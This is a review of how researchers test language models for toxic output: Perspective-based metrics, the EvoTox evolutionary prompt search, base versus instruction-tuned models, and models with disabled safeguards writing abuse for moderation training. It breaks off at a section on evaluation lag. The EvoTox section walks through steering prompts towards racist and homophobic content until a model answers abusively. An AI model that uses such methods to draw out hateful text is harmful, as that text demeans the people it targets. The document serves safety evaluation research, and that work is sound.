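# Testing new language models for toxic output: how access, cost and model choice limit what is known

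## What is measured when a language model is tested for toxic output?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Its developers train it on huge amounts of text, much of it from the web and some of it abusive. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) scored the web pages OpenAI had used to train GPT-2, an early model, and classed 4.3% as toxic. A model that has learned from such pages can produce similar text in a chat window, a tutoring program or an email autocomplete. Researchers measure how often this happens by giving a model prompts (pieces of text to continue or answer) and scoring what it writes.

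### What counts as toxic

The usual definition of toxicity comes from Perspective API, a free scoring service run by Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Its page *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. The service also gives separate scores for narrower attributes, including insult, profanity, threat and identity attack. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) applies the definition almost word for word to language models. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) adds that neutral statements, factual content and polite disagreement are not toxic.

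The definition depends on how readers react, so it matters who the readers are. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had been harassed were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic. Researchers also lack a shared definition, according to *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), which compares several published definitions and settles on one made up of hate speech, abusive language and sexual harassment.

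Hate speech is narrower than toxicity. The United Nations page *Understanding hate speech* defines it as communication that attacks or demeans people for who they are, for instance their religion, ethnicity or gender, and adds that international human rights law contains no universal definition. Shouting at a stranger about his parking is toxic but is not hate speech. Benchmarks (standard tests used to compare models) differ in what they count as hate. In *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the organisation MLCommons, a response falls under "Hate" only if it demeans people over sensitive personal characteristics. Demeaning them over their profession, politics or criminal record is acceptable in that category, so a model could insult politicians over their politics without lowering its score there. *SalamahBench* (2026), which tests Arabic models, borrows the MLCommons categories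 but maps other datasets' labels "insult" and "toxic language" to "Hate", so figures for hate in two reports can cover different kinds of text.

Bias is a pattern across many outputs. *Guardians and Offenders* (2025), a survey of research on harmful output, describes it as systematic, skewed disparities in what a model produces, such as unfair representation of groups. A model that writes warmer job references for men than for women is biased even if every letter is courteous. The software described in *Evaluating Large Language Models with fmeval* (Schwöbel, Vasist and colleagues, 2024) tests for toxicity and stereotyping in different ways. Its toxicity test scores what the model writes, while its stereotyping test needs no written output. The stereotyping test uses pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, and records how often the model assigns a higher probability to the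 more stereotyped one. A result of 0.5 means no overall preference.

Help with dangerous acts is a separate kind of output, because instructions for making a nerve agent can be worded politely. *AILuminate* gives such help its own categories, including violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons. Some researchers use "toxicity" for all of these kinds of output. For example, the labels in *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2025) include illegal activity, economic harm and political campaigning. A low score for toxicity as Perspective defines it is no evidence about whether a model produces output in any of these categories.

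### Unasked, under pressure, on request

A language model considered as a source of toxic text is a toxicity generator, and tests look at it in three quite different situations.

In one case, a user gives the model a harmless sentence to finish, and the model finishes it with an insult. Researchers call this toxic degeneration. *GLaM* (2021), which introduced a Google language model of that name, defines it as the production of unintentionally toxic text. *GLaM* notes that even one toxic suggestion in a hundred would be a serious problem for many applications.

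Red teaming means trying to make a model produce harmful output in order to find its weaknesses. Testers can write the prompts by hand, reuse old ones or automate the search for them. *QuEst* (2025) draws 20,000 prompts from a red-teaming dataset published by the AI company Anthropic. *How Toxic Can You Get?* (2025) uses a second model to generate prompts for the model being tested, and repeats each testing session 100 times to reduce the effect of chance. Red teamers often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts judged to have produced the intended harmful output. This rate depends as much on the attack as on the model, so a weak or hurried attack makes almost any model look safe.

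Finally, a user may ask for toxic text, sometimes for a benign purpose such as training a moderation filter. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *Lessons learned from generation of toxic texts with LLMs*, had models with disabled safeguards rewrite neutral sentences as abusive ones, then used the results to train systems that clean up abusive text. The models' output was repetitive, with between 293 and 386 different insults in each machine-written training set, compared with 390 in the human-written one, and often one swear word used far more than the rest. Systems trained on the machine-written sets performed worse. When safeguards are in place, models may produce little toxic text to study. *ToxiGAN* (2026) reports that GPT-4 and Llama 3 remained reluctant or failed to write explicitly toxic text despite prompts designed to obtain it.

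A result from one of these situations does not show how the model will behave in another. A model may write an insult whenever someone asks for one but never do so without being asked. Refusing every direct request also doesn't rule out toxic output when the model completes half a sentence from a web forum.

### One test, step by step

*RealToxicityPrompts* supplied the pattern for much of the later work on harmless prompts, and its stages are easy to follow.

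The prompts came from OpenWebText, a public collection of English web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Gehman and colleagues split the pages into sentences, scored each sentence with Perspective API, and drew 25,000 from each quarter of the 0-to-1 scale. Toxic sentences are rare online, so a simple random sample would have contained very few of them. They cut each of the 100,000 sentences in two and used the first half, about twelve words or word fragments on average, as the prompt. About 22,000 of these prompts were themselves toxic and 77,000 were not.

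Separating toxic from non-toxic prompts matters because models tend to match the tone of their prompts. In the original web sentences, a toxic first half made a toxic second half very slightly less likely, but *GLaM* shows that the toxicity of a model's continuations closely followed that of the prompts. An average over all prompts would therefore depend on how many toxic ones the tester included.

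Each model then continued each prompt 25 times, because a language model's output usually varies from one run to the next. At every step the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the program draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors likely tokens; at 1, the value in this test, the probabilities are left unchanged. A second setting, top-p, was 0.9, which limits the draw to the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. Each continuation could be up to 20 tokens long.

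Perspective API then scored the continuations. It is a toxicity classifier, a program that gives a text a toxicity score, usually between 0 and 1. Jigsaw calibrated it so that the score can be read as a probability. Gehman and colleagues checked it on 100 outputs from GPT-2, and their own judgement matched its scores on 80% of them. Jigsaw will close the service on 31 December 2026, and researchers already use other tools. These include Detoxify, a classifier that anyone can download, and judge models, which are language models that grade another model's output. *Jagged Judges* (2026) gives its judge model a written toxicity policy and a scale from 1 to 5. Researchers have no agreed rule for converting a 3 on that scale into a Perspective score.

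A tester who counts toxic outputs instead of averaging their scores also needs a threshold. Gehman and colleagues set it at 0.5. *Probing AI Safety with Source Code* (2025) uses the same threshold and explains that at least half of readers would perceive text scoring above it as toxic. With this threshold, an output scoring 0.51 counts as much as one scoring 0.98, and an output scoring 0.49 does not count.

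What remains is to reduce millions of scores to a few numbers per model. Suppose there are N prompts and k outputs for each, and write sᵢⱼ for the score of output j on prompt i. The two measures in *RealToxicityPrompts* are:

Expected maximum toxicity = (1/N) × Σᵢ max(sᵢ₁, …, sᵢₖ)

Toxicity probability = (number of prompts i for which max(sᵢ₁, …, sᵢₖ) ≥ 0.5) / N

In words, expected maximum toxicity takes the worst output for each prompt and averages these worst cases over the prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts that yielded at least one output at or above the threshold. Here is an invented example with four prompts and three outputs each:

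| Prompt | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Four different figures correctly summarize this test. The expected maximum toxicity is (0.62 + 0.20 + 0.91 + 0.07) / 4 = 0.45. The toxicity probability is 0.50, because two of the four prompts, A and C, produced at least one toxic output. But only three of the twelve outputs (25%) are toxic, and the average of all twelve scores is 0.23.

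### Why the number of outputs matters

Both measures look at the worst output, and the more outputs a tester draws, the worse the worst one is likely to be. If each output has the same chance p of passing the threshold, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k outputs passes is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p, the chance that a single output is toxic, is 2%, the chance of seeing at least one toxic output from the same model rises with the number of outputs sampled. It is about 10% for five outputs, about 40% for 25 (1 − 0.98^25) and 87% for 100.

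Gehman and colleagues also had their models write without a prompt, generating 10,000 passages from each and drawing repeated samples from that pool. GPT-2's expected maximum toxicity rose from 0.44 for samples of 25 to 0.65 for samples of 100. For most of the models, expected maximum toxicity passed 0.9 within 1,000 outputs.

The formula treats all prompts as equally risky, although some are riskier than others. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), a replication study, found that 4.2% of GPT-2's individual outputs passed 0.5 on non-toxic prompts. For 25 outputs, the formula converts that rate to a toxicity probability of 66%, whereas Gehman and colleagues had measured 48% for the same model and type of prompt. The two set-ups differ, so this is only a rough check, but one would expect the measured figure to be lower if the risk is concentrated in certain prompts.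 The 2020 data include 1,225 such prompts, each of which drew at least one output scoring 0.9 from every model tested in its original form.

Later studies often keep the dataset but change other parts of the test. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) uses 30,000 of the 2020 prompts, with one output per prompt and Detoxify as the scorer. With only one output, the highest score is the only score, so expected maximum toxicity becomes an ordinary average. Figures from such a run are not comparable with those from 2020, even if both are called expected maximum toxicity. The choice of summary can matter just as much. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026), four models had maximum scores between 94% and 97%, while between 34% and 40% of their outputs counted as toxic.

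Papers sometimes keep a measure's name but change its description. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) reports both of the 2020 measures, but describes toxicity probability as an average score and expected maximum toxicity as the highest score a model could reach. On toxic prompts, it reports a toxicity probability of 98.41% and an expected maximum toxicity of 0.84 for Gemma 7B. An average cannot be higher than the maximum of the same scores, so at least one of these descriptions must be wrong. The numbers fit the 2020 definitions better, so the researchers probably used those.

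### Which model, in which state

Testers can download the parameters of an open-weight model, the numbers it learned in training, and run it on their own hardware for as long as they like. They can use a closed model only through a service that its developer or a partner runs. *RealToxicityPrompts* tested both kinds. Gehman and colleagues ran GPT-2 themselves, using the smallest version because their budget allowed nothing larger. For GPT-3, they used an academic access programme at OpenAI.

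Test results also depend on how far the developer has trained the model. A base model has learned only to continue text. Developers turn it into an instruction-tuned model by training it further on examples of requests and good answers, often to make it decline harmful requests. The two versions can behave quite differently even when their names are similar. When Zhang and colleagues gave both versions of Llama 3.1 8B the same non-toxic prompts, the toxicity probability was about 20% for the base model and under 3% for the instruction-tuned one. The 2020 prompts are half-sentences, which suit base models because they continue text. An instruction-tuned model may instead treat the fragment as a message and reply to it.

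The model may also refuse. A refusal ("I'm sorry, but I cannot fulfill that request") is polite, so a toxicity classifier gives it a low score, and in the averages it looks the same as a harmless continuation. That may be enough for someone choosing a chatbot, but it doesn't show what the model would write if the refusal failed. *Probing AI Safety with Source Code* reports that models refuse some prompts only part of the time, and therefore takes five outputs per prompt. A refusal can also follow toxic text, as in one output that Zhang and colleagues print, which completes an obscene insult and then declines to engage with such language.

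Developers revise models without renaming them, so a careful tester records the snapshot, one fixed and dated version. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026) lists some models under dated names, such as deepseek-r1-0528 and mistral-large-2512, and others under undated names, such as gpt-5.4 and gemini-3.1-pro-preview. If a developer later assigns an undated name to a different version, readers cannot tell from the name alone which version produced the published result.

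The same snapshot can run under many configurations. A configuration includes the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's text), the temperature, any reasoning mode in which the model works through a problem before answering, and any filters on input or output. The system under test is the model together with its configuration. Two of the five "models" in *RealToxicityPrompts* are one model, CTRL, run with two different control codes in front of the text, one for general web writing and one for Wikipedia. Without a prompt, its output was much less toxic with the Wikipedia code. According to the dataset's website, at the Allen Institute for AI, the team analysed GPT-3's output without OpenAI's content filter, so the GPT-3 scores do not describe what a customer with the filter switched on would have seen.

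A toxicity score applies only to one snapshot of a model, in one configuration, as scored by one tool. Developers keep replacing the snapshots and configurations, and the tool can change too. *TriEval* (2026) avoids Perspective API partly because revisions to the service make old results hard to reproduce. Nobody can work out a missing score from a model's design. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, argue that some behaviour stays unknown until a particular input brings it out, and that studies of small models may not reflect what happens in larger ones. The test therefore has to be run again for each new release. Schwöbel and colleagues estimate that running every available metric, toxicity among many others, takes up to several days for a single model. The 2020 prompts are still in use six years later, but the scores published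 with them are for GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and CTRL.

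## How is toxic text drawn out of models, and what have the tests found?

A fixed list of prompts, such as the one from 2020, can reveal only the toxic output that those prompts trigger, so some researchers let a program improve the prompts during the test. Others ask models outright for toxic text because they need examples of abuse to train detection software. A tester records a refusal as a result, but a researcher collecting examples gains nothing from it and may switch to another model.

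### EvoTox: searching for worse answers

*How Toxic Can You Get?* describes EvoTox, a test program by Corbo, Bancale and colleagues. It uses an evolution strategy, a method that makes altered copies of a candidate solution, tries them all and keeps the best. The candidate here is a prompt. Besides the model under test, EvoTox needs Perspective API and a second language model, the prompt generator, which rephrases prompts. A session runs as follows:

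1. EvoTox picks a first prompt, the seed, from HarmfulQA, a published set of about 1,900 questions that may lead to harmful answers.
2. The prompt generator writes five variants of the prompt. Each leans towards one kind of hostile content: homophobic, insulting, racist, sexist or toxic in general.
3. The model under test answers every variant in a fresh conversation.
4. Perspective scores each answer for six attributes, among them insult, threat and identity attack. The highest of the six becomes the variant's score.
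5. The best variant replaces the current prompt if its score is at least as high. Otherwise EvoTox keeps the current prompt.
6. The program returns to step 2, for ten rounds in all.

In symbols, let R(p) be the model's answer to prompt p, and let s_c be the Perspective score for attribute c. The search maximizes the fitness of the prompt:

f(p) = max over c of s_c(R(p))

Each round compares the current prompt with λ new variants, here five, so specialists call the method a "(1+λ) evolution strategy". Suppose the answer to the current prompt scores 0.12 and the answers to the five variants score 0.05, 0.20, 0.08, 0.31 and 0.11. The variant whose answer scored 0.31 becomes the current prompt for the next round. If the answers to the next five variants all score below 0.31, it remains the current prompt for another round.

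Corbo and colleagues tested four open-access models: Mistral 7B (7 billion parameters), Llama 3 8B, the standard Vicuna 13B and DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion). A fifth, an uncensored version of Vicuna 13B without safety training, only generated prompts. Each tested model faced prompts from itself, from the standard Vicuna and from the uncensored Vicuna, which makes eleven pairings. With four versions of EvoTox, 100 sessions per pairing and 50 variants per session, the experiment comes to about 220,000 scored answers.

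The researchers requested a temperature of 1.0 for every model, but according to a footnote, DeepSeek's service multiplies the requested value by 0.3. DeepSeek-V3 therefore ran at 0.3, which makes unlikely wordings rarer, so its scores are not strictly comparable with those of the other models.

### How much the search gains

The simplest comparison was random search, which draws questions from HarmfulQA without improving them. It was allowed as many tests as EvoTox, so neither method gained an advantage by drawing more answers. The researchers also tried two published lists of harmful requests, a collection of known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), and AutoDAN, a program that evolves jailbreaks.

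They compared methods by the Vargha–Delaney effect size:

Â = P(A > B) + ½ P(A = B)

This is the probability that a randomly chosen session of method A found a more toxic answer than a randomly chosen session of method B, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means no difference, and 0.71 or more is conventionally considered large. EvoTox scored above 0.9 against every other method in every pairing, reaching up to 1.0 against random search and 0.99 against jailbreaks. A value of 1.0 means that every EvoTox session beat every random-search session. The measure doesn't reflect the size of the difference, so a method that always scored 0.31 for toxicity against another's 0.30 would also get 1.0.

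The comparison with jailbreaks favoured EvoTox because it measured toxic wording, which EvoTox is designed to find. Jailbreaks are designed to get a forbidden question answered, and the answer can be polite. AutoDAN had the lowest refusal rate of all the methods, yet its answers had much lower toxicity scores. Despite EvoTox's advantage, known jailbreaks reached higher peaks in some pairings, though not on average. Random search is the fairer comparison because it starts from the same questions and isn't designed for a different goal.

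Perspective both guided the search and measured its success, so the search might have found prompts that triggered quirks of the classifier without making the answers any nastier to a human reader. To check this, Corbo and colleagues asked 30 psychologists and psychotherapists to rate answers from 1 (not toxic) to 5 (extremely toxic). Answers to the seed prompts averaged 1.6, and answers to the evolved prompts averaged 4.5. Agreement among the raters was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42 in one survey and 0.43 in the other (0 means chance agreement and 1 full agreement). The raters were all Western Europeans and saw only 60 answers, but a gap this wide is hard to attribute to the classifier's quirks.

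The experts' ratings are harsher than the Perspective scores suggest. In preliminary runs the average score levelled off at about 0.35, below the usual threshold of 0.5, so a typical session would have ended without an answer that counted as toxic. The experts, however, found the sampled answers very or extremely toxic. The 30 evolved answers in the sample may have been worse than average. Perspective may also give low scores to contempt for a group when it is politely worded, and EvoTox steers towards this kind of content.

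### What makes a search succeed

The four versions of EvoTox differed in how much information the prompt generator received. The plain version gave it only examples of rephrasing and the prompt to change. Another also gave it the toxicity score of the last answer. A third added a penalty that halved any score above 0.35, so that the search would not settle too early on a moderately successful prompt. On average these versions did about equally well, but the one with the penalty found the highest peak in 54% of cases, against 36% for the version with scores alone and 9% for the plain one. Adding a history of earlier attempts generally made the results worse, perhaps because the longer instructions distracted the prompt generator.

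The choice of prompt generator mattered more than its size. The uncensored Vicuna drew out more toxic answers than the tested models did when they wrote their own prompts, with an effect size above 0.64, the conventional limit for a medium effect. So a model's toxicity score depends partly on the safety training of the prompt generator, and will tend to be lower when that training is stronger.

Racist and homophobic variants won most often. Racist ones made up as much as 32% of the winning variants and homophobic ones as much as 30%. If all five kinds worked equally well, each would make up 20%. Racist variants came first for Llama 3 and Mistral, and homophobic ones for Vicuna and DeepSeek-V3. General toxicity came last for all four models, so a test that used only general insults would miss some of the easiest ways to get a toxic answer.

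Corbo and colleagues also wanted prompts that a person might type. They asked 81 people to compare the fluency of prompts on a scale from −1 (the other prompt is much more fluent) to 1 (the EvoTox prompt is much more fluent). EvoTox averaged 0.50 against jailbreaks, 0.13 against AutoDAN and −0.14 against the original questions. The raters often disagreed, but the EvoTox prompts evidently read more like ordinary language than most jailbreaks do. However, the program deliberately pushes prompts towards hostile content and chooses the worst of dozens of variants, so its results show how toxic a model's answers can become, but very little about how often users will see such answers.

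With the same number of tests, the search took 22% longer than other methods on Mistral, 27% longer on Llama 3 and 35% longer on Vicuna. The researchers did not time it on DeepSeek-V3 because they reached that model through an outside service whose speed they could not control.

Later programs work with several prompts at once. *ToxSearch* (Shelar and Desell, 2025) introduced a program that keeps a population of competing prompts and makes new ones by altering one prompt or combining parts of two. Shelar (2026) notes in *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* that such searches often narrow to a small family of similar prompts. His revised program therefore keeps separate groups of prompts and develops each one. In preliminary results, the highest toxicity score rose from about 0.47 to about 0.73, and the median score of the ten best prompts rose from 0.45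 to 0.66.

With the usual threshold of 0.5, the older program would have found no toxic output and the newer one a good deal. A peak score is therefore only a lower limit on how toxic the model's output can get. Old searches are also of limited use for new models. Shelar and Desell found that prompts evolved on Llama 3.1 8B lost about half of their toxicity on most other models.

A search program wastes queries if it keeps getting refusals, so refusals need special treatment. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) reduces the score of a refused prompt by 15%. The program counts an answer as a refusal if it has one to four sentences, ends in a full stop or question mark, and matches one of 78 fixed patterns. This rule is quick and repeatable, but it would miss a five-sentence refusal. EvoTox also uses a list of set phrases to measure refusal rates,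 so rates from different studies can differ simply because their lists do.

### How much difference instruction tuning makes

All four models that EvoTox tested already had safety training. Seeing what further training changes requires giving the same prompts to models with and without it. Zhang and colleagues did this for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and also tested three other open-weight models. They took their prompts from DecodingTrust, a 2023 test suite with separate sets of toxic and non-toxic prompts, and scored the output with Perspective. In the table, "Instruct" marks the instruction-tuned versions.

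| Model | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 98.41% | 20.92% | 0.84 | 0.35 |
| Bloom 7B | 95.57% | 10.33% | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.75% | 20.33% | 0.84 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 62.79% | 2.58% | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Mistral 7B | 99.50% | 21.67% | 0.86 | 0.35 |
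| Mistral 7B Instruct | 79.26% | 4.67% | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 86.96% | 5.92% | 0.84 | 0.33 |

On non-toxic prompts, instruction tuning helped Mistral almost as much as Llama. On toxic prompts, it helped both much less. Llama's instruction-tuned version still produced toxic output for 63% of them and Mistral's for 79%. A model that behaves well in polite conversation may still respond to abuse with abuse, so a tester who used only harmless prompts would wrongly conclude that instruction tuning had nearly solved the problem. When Zhang and colleagues read a selection of highly toxic outputs, they found that the type of toxicity usually carried over from the prompt, so that insults led to insults and sexual language to sexual language.

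The percentages also fit the usual definition of toxicity probability better than the paper's description of it. All seven values for non-toxic prompts match whole multiples of 1/1,200 when rounded to two decimal places. For example, 2.58% is 31 out of 1,200. Average scores are unlikely to all match such multiples, so the figures are almost certainly shares of 1,200 prompts.

The table's figure for Bloom's expected maximum toxicity on non-toxic prompts may be a mistake. It is only 0.09, although about one prompt in ten led to an output at or above the threshold. If the threshold was 0.5, those prompts alone contribute at least 0.05 to the average, so the highest scores for the other prompts would have to average no more than about 0.04. This is possible, but Mistral's instruction-tuned version reached 0.19 even though fewer prompts led it to produce such outputs.

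Zhang and colleagues also tried to find which words in a prompt trigger toxic output. For prompts whose output scored at least 0.8, they used a method called integrated gradients to estimate how much each token contributed to the result. Nouns made up 25% of the influential tokens in the prompts, more than any other part of speech, and the researchers conclude that nouns are important triggers. But nouns are common in nearly all English text, so supporting this conclusion would require showing that they are more common among influential tokens than among the rest, or more common in these prompts than in prompts that led to harmless output.

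They similarly conclude from the prompts' grammar that short, blunt sentences encourage toxicity. Their evidence is that 34% of the influential tokens in the prompts were roots, meaning the main word of a sentence. A sentence has only one root, so if whole sentences had been analysed, roots should have made up a much smaller share unless they were especially influential. But the researchers had first grouped the influential tokens into short phrases. If the grammar software treated each phrase as a sentence, it would have found many roots whatever the original prompts looked like.

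### Models as writers of toxic training data

Developers of moderation software need many examples of abuse, but collecting them from real people is expensive and raises ethical concerns. According to the survey *Guardians and Offenders*, researchers use models to write such examples, partly to rely less on sensitive real data and partly to cover languages with little data. One collection it describes includes machine-written toxic prompts in 22 Indic languages. Other researchers use machine-written text to test existing filters.

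The value of machine-written toxic text depends on whether a classifier trained on it can detect real abuse, so researchers usually train one and test it on text that people have labelled. *ToxiLab* (2024) did this with six families of open models: Llama 2, Vicuna, Mistral, Falcon, Bloom and Gemma. It compared them with GPT-4, using five datasets, which covered hate speech, sexual content, violence, self-harm and attacks on political figures.

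The researchers first asked the models for toxic text and measured how much of the output was usable. For hate speech, Mistral and Vicuna produced usable text at least 85% of the time, Falcon at most 30%, and Llama 2 and Bloom at most 10%, while Gemma refused. For political content, the larger Llama 2 model, with 13 billion parameters, succeeded at least 85% of the time and Gemma at least 50%. How often a model produces usable toxic text therefore depends heavily on the kind requested.

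The researchers trained only Mistral and Vicuna further on labelled examples, and the detailed results are for Mistral. These results are F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and combine precision (the share of flagged texts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags). For hate speech, classifiers trained on text from the original Mistral scored 0.608, and those trained on text from GPT-4 scored 0.628. Training Mistral further on a mixture of hateful, violent and sexual content raised its score to 0.672, but training it further on hate speech alone lowered the score to 0.590 or less. For sexual content, the mixture raised F1 from 0.534 to 0.835. For self-harm, which the mixture did not include, the longest training run left F1 slightly below its starting point.

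The appendix to *ToxiLab* reports less encouraging results. In its comparison of hate-speech classifiers, recall was between 15% and 25%, so they missed at least three quarters of the hateful texts. They still labelled more than 80% of all texts correctly. These figures imply that only about 11% of the texts can have been hateful, which is why a classifier could be right most of the time while missing most of the hateful texts. F1 for the original Mistral was 0.202 in the appendix, a third of the figure in the main results. Hateful comments are also rare on most websites, so the appendix may be the better guide to how such a classifier would perform in use.

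### Do aligned models write weak examples?

*ToxiGAN* avoids asking a large language model for abuse by using Llama 3.2 only to write neutral sentences. Small generators, one for each class of toxic text, learn to write sentences as unlike the neutral ones as possible, while a discriminator (a classifier trained alongside them) checks that their output still resembles real posts. The paper compares this system with several other ways of filling up a dataset, including direct requests to Mistral, Llama 3.2, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. It replaces half of the training data in each of four hate-speech datasets with generated text, then trains classifiers on the result.

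BERT, a language model often used for classification, had an average F1 of 44.0% for hateful text without generated examples. Adding examples from ToxiGAN raised this to 46.7%, and putting back the real examples that the researchers had removed raised it to 46.4%. Examples from GPT-4.1 lowered it to 42.7%, and examples from GPT-4o left it almost unchanged at 43.9%. Translating real examples into German and back, a much simpler technique, gave 45.6%.

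*ToxiGAN* suggests that safety training is responsible, because models trained to avoid toxic language write bland examples. This is plausible but remains a hypothesis. The study did not report how often the models refused, and its chart of toxicity scores omits the text they wrote. Another possible explanation is that some of the models were small. The version labelled GPT-4.1 was GPT-4.1 nano, and the Llama model had only one billion parameters. Small models may write poor examples of anything. The results also vary by dataset. On a collection of racist and sexist tweets, GPT-4o's examples were slightly more useful than ToxiGAN's, which would be surprising if safety training made every example it wrote bland.

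Pletenev and colleagues removed this possible cause by using models with disabled safeguards, but still got worse results than with human text. They trained detoxifiers, which rewrite toxic sentences as neutral ones, on pairs of sentences with the same meaning, one toxic and one neutral. Five models wrote toxic versions of neutral sentences from ParaDetox, a collection of such pairs made by people, and of negative film reviews from the SST-2 dataset. The researchers trained the same language model, BART, separately on each of the ten resulting sets and tested it on human-written sentences from ParaDetox.

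The detoxifiers were judged by a joint metric that combines three scores: whether the rewritten sentence is non-toxic, how close it stays to the original meaning, and how fluent it is. The joint metric is roughly the product of the three, so a detoxifier that does badly on any one of them gets a low result.

| Source of the sentences | Writer of the toxic half | Different insults in the training set | Joint score |
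|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox | People | 390 | 0.481 |
| ParaDetox | Llama 3 8B | 342 | 0.434 |
| ParaDetox | Llama 3 72B | 293 | 0.451 |
| ParaDetox | Qwen3 8B | 320 | 0.428 |
| ParaDetox | Qwen3 32B | 367 | 0.455 |
| ParaDetox | Cogito v1 8B | 310 | 0.459 |
| SST-2 | Llama 3 8B | 353 | 0.322 |
| SST-2 | Llama 3 72B | 326 | 0.362 |
| SST-2 | Qwen3 8B | 363 | 0.349 |
| SST-2 | Qwen3 32B | 386 | 0.338 |
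| SST-2 | Cogito v1 8B | 371 | 0.334 |

The best of the other ten detoxifiers had a joint score about 5% lower than the one trained on human text, and the worst had a score about a third lower. Pletenev and colleagues attribute this mainly to a lack of variety in the models' insults.

Their own figures do not support this explanation well. The SST-2 set by Qwen3 32B has 386 different insults, almost as many as the human set, but its detoxifier scored only 0.338. The ParaDetox set by Llama 3 72B has the fewest different insults, 293, and its detoxifier scored 0.451. Across the ten machine-written sets, the correlation between the number of different insults and the joint score is about −0.6, so sets with more varied insults tended to do worse. Most of that correlation comes from the difference between the two sources. It is close to zero within ParaDetox and about −0.5 within SST-2, although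 five sets each are too few to establish a trend.

A count of different insults may be too crude, because a model could use 385 of them once and one of them thousands of times. The researchers show that Qwen3 32B used its most frequent swear word 15,413 times, compared with 6,080 for the most frequent one in the human data. The top word made up about 56% of all uses of the five most frequent toxic words for Qwen3 32B, 41% for Llama 3 8B and 42% for people. But this argument also has difficulties, because Llama 3 8B was no more repetitive than people by this measure, yet its detoxifiers scored lower than those of Qwen3 32B for both sources.

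Loss of meaning explains more of the difference. The similarity score was 0.634 for human text and between 0.62 and 0.65 for the ParaDetox sets, but only between 0.47 and 0.56 for the SST-2 sets. Pletenev and colleagues observe that adding abuse to an already negative review often distorts what it said. The SST-2 detoxifiers also learned from film reviews and then had to rewrite a different kind of sentence. Lack of variety may well contribute to the smaller remaining gap of 0.02 to 0.05 between human and machine-written text from the same source, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause.

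In a section of the paper headed "Human Evaluation", GPT-4.1 compared the detoxifiers' sentences. It chose those from the detoxifier trained on human text in 51% to 62% of cases, excluding ties. The lower figure is barely above the 50% expected by chance. No people rated the sentences, so these percentages don't measure human preference.

### How refusals decide which models researchers study

*PersonaHate* (2026) measured how often three closed models refuse direct requests for hateful text about various groups. Each model received 3,400 requests. GPT-4o mini refused 96.2% of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku refused them all. Researchers who need thousands of toxic examples will therefore use other models.

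Studies of machine-written toxic text therefore tend to use open models that comply, or models modified to comply. *ToxiLab* began with six model families and kept two, after the others failed to write enough usable hate speech. Pletenev and colleagues used modified models throughout. *ToxiGAN* is designed so that the large language model doesn't have to write anything objectionable. Even in EvoTox, where refusals are a valid result, an uncensored model was the most effective prompt generator.

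The reason for leaving a model out is closely connected with what the study is about, so the excluded models might have produced different toxic text, or hardly any. The finding that models use a narrow range of insults comes from five modified models in three families, none of them closed. The models may have had a narrow range from the start, their safety training may have made rarer insults less likely, or the modification may have changed their style. Without the unmodified models for comparison, nobody can separate these causes.

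Refusals can also skew the text that researchers do obtain. A model that refuses only some requests will supply more examples about some groups than about others, and *PersonaHate* warns that datasets may lean towards whatever passes the models' safeguards. Going by Llama 2's results in *ToxiLab*, a researcher who kept everything the 13-billion-parameter version wrote would collect many attacks on politicians but very little hate speech. A classifier trained on that collection would be weakest at detecting hate speech, which the model's developers had tried hardest to prevent.

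It is convenient to reuse a model that is already known to produce toxic text when asked. Versions of Mistral 7B, a model from 2023, appear in *ToxiLab*, the EvoTox experiments, *ToxiGAN*, and the study by Zhang and colleagues.

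## How far do published evaluations trail new releases?

Toxicity researchers reuse old models such as Mistral 7B. How much this matters depends on how quickly better models replace them and how old the tested models usually are when a study appears. The evaluation lag is the time between a model's release and the publication of a study that tests it. Three audits from 2026 measure this lag, or something close to it, in medicine, education, coding and other fields.

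### How quickly the leading model changes

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The difference between two scores shows how far apart the models are, but a single score has no meaning by itself.

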